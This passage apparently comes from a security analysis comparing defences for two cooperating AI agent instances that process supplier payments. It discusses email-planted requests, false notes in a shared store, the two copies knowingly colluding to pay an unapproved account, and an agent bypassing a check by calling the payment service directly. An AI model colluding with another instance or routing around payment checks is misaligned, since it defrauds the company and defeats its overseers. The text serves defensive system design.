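Mellafe Zuvic insists that no part of the policy may come from a model, even indirectly. If B could add accounts to the approved list, an email that persuaded B to pay the wrong account could also persuade it to approve that account first.

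### A and B under each design

Nobody has tested all these designs on the same pair of instances, so the next table is an inference from how they work. It shows whether each design would stop B from entering an account number the company has not approved.

| Design | A passes on a planted request | B reads a false note | B knowingly helps A |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL on A and B separately, with no policy on account numbers | No | No, if B's plan takes the number from the notes | No |
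| Multi-CaMeL, with a policy that account numbers need a trusted source | Yes | Only if the notes keep their labels | Only if the number came from outside text |
| SEAgent, with email labelled unfiltered | Yes | Only if the notes are labelled unfiltered too | Only if A is labelled unfiltered |
| B can use only the authority that came with the request | Yes | No, if B's own job allows the change | Yes, unless B can use a token from another job |
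| Separate stores and credentials | No | Yes | No |
| Only accounts on a verified list | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A person confirms each new account | Yes, if the person checks it independently | Yes, if the person checks it independently | Yes, if the person checks it independently |

CaMeL does little to stop copies from knowingly cooperating, because it trusts the planner. If A's planner decides to ask for an unapproved payment and B's planner agrees, only a policy on the payment itself can stop it, because the request contains no outside text and the plan is exactly what B intended.

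Restricting B to the authority that came with A's request would stop both the planted request and the collusion. But B could then do nothing for A that A's own token does not allow, which removes most of the reason for having B. The restriction would also not stop the false note, because in that case B is doing an authorised job for the finance manager, with a proper token, but using the wrong number.

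Separate stores prevent A from influencing B through shared notes, as long as A cannot write anything that B reads. Separate credentials stop A from calling the payment service under B's identity, and let the service's log show which instance made a request. Neither measure protects B against a message that A is allowed to send. With separate stores, the company also loses whatever it gained from sharing notes. It could keep some of that benefit by letting A write to B's store only in a fixed format, such as an invoice number and a due date, which leaves no room for a claim about a new bank.

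The verified list blocks all three routes because it doesn't depend on what either instance read or what its goals were. But it controls only where the money goes, so B could still pay a genuine supplier twice, or pay an unapproved invoice, unless other rules cover amounts and approvals.

The check also has to be on every route to the payment service. Surapani and colleagues compare several places to put it. A check close to the model has the most information about the task, but an agent may get around it, for example by running a command that calls the service directly. A check inside the payment service is much harder to avoid but may receive only B's credential. That is enough for checking the account number, because the service can compare the number against a list without any information about the task.

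### Who writes the rules and what they cost

The makers of these systems can supply the enforcement software, but they cannot know which accounts belong to Acme. In the payment example, finance staff would have to maintain the list of accounts and decide who may change it. Security staff would label the tools and data stores, and keep the rules where neither A nor B can edit them.

The amount of work varies. Muruaga needed three to nine forbidden pairs of actions for each type of task, plus up to eight longer sequences. Ji and colleagues had a language model propose labels and people correct them, which saves time but lets a model influence the policy, and one wrong label can open a path from email to payments.

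Each design hinders different legitimate tasks. CaMeL performs poorly on tasks whose steps depend on a document's contents. SEAgent's rules would block any legitimate payment prompted by an outside email, and most invoices arrive by email. A verified list would block the payment to Acme's temporary account after the flood.

Human approval can recover some of these cases, but only if people have time to think about each request. Willison predicted in 2023 that users of assistants would learn to click "OK" as fast as possible. Surapani and colleagues recommend showing people the exact action, its details and the sources that influenced it, and letting them change, accept or refuse the request.

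For a change of bank details, ordinary code rather than B should produce this display from the actual tool call, because a deceived B would repeat the false story and a colluding B could invent one. The display should show the old and new account numbers and that the new one came from an outside email. The person should then phone Acme on a number already on file, not one from the email.

The approval should also apply only to what the person saw. Muruaga ties each approval to the exact action, target and values, and allows it to be used only once. If B changed a digit of the account number afterwards, the approval would no longer match.

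A supplier might change banks once in several years, so a phone call each time would take the company very little time. Asking someone to approve every payment would take far more.
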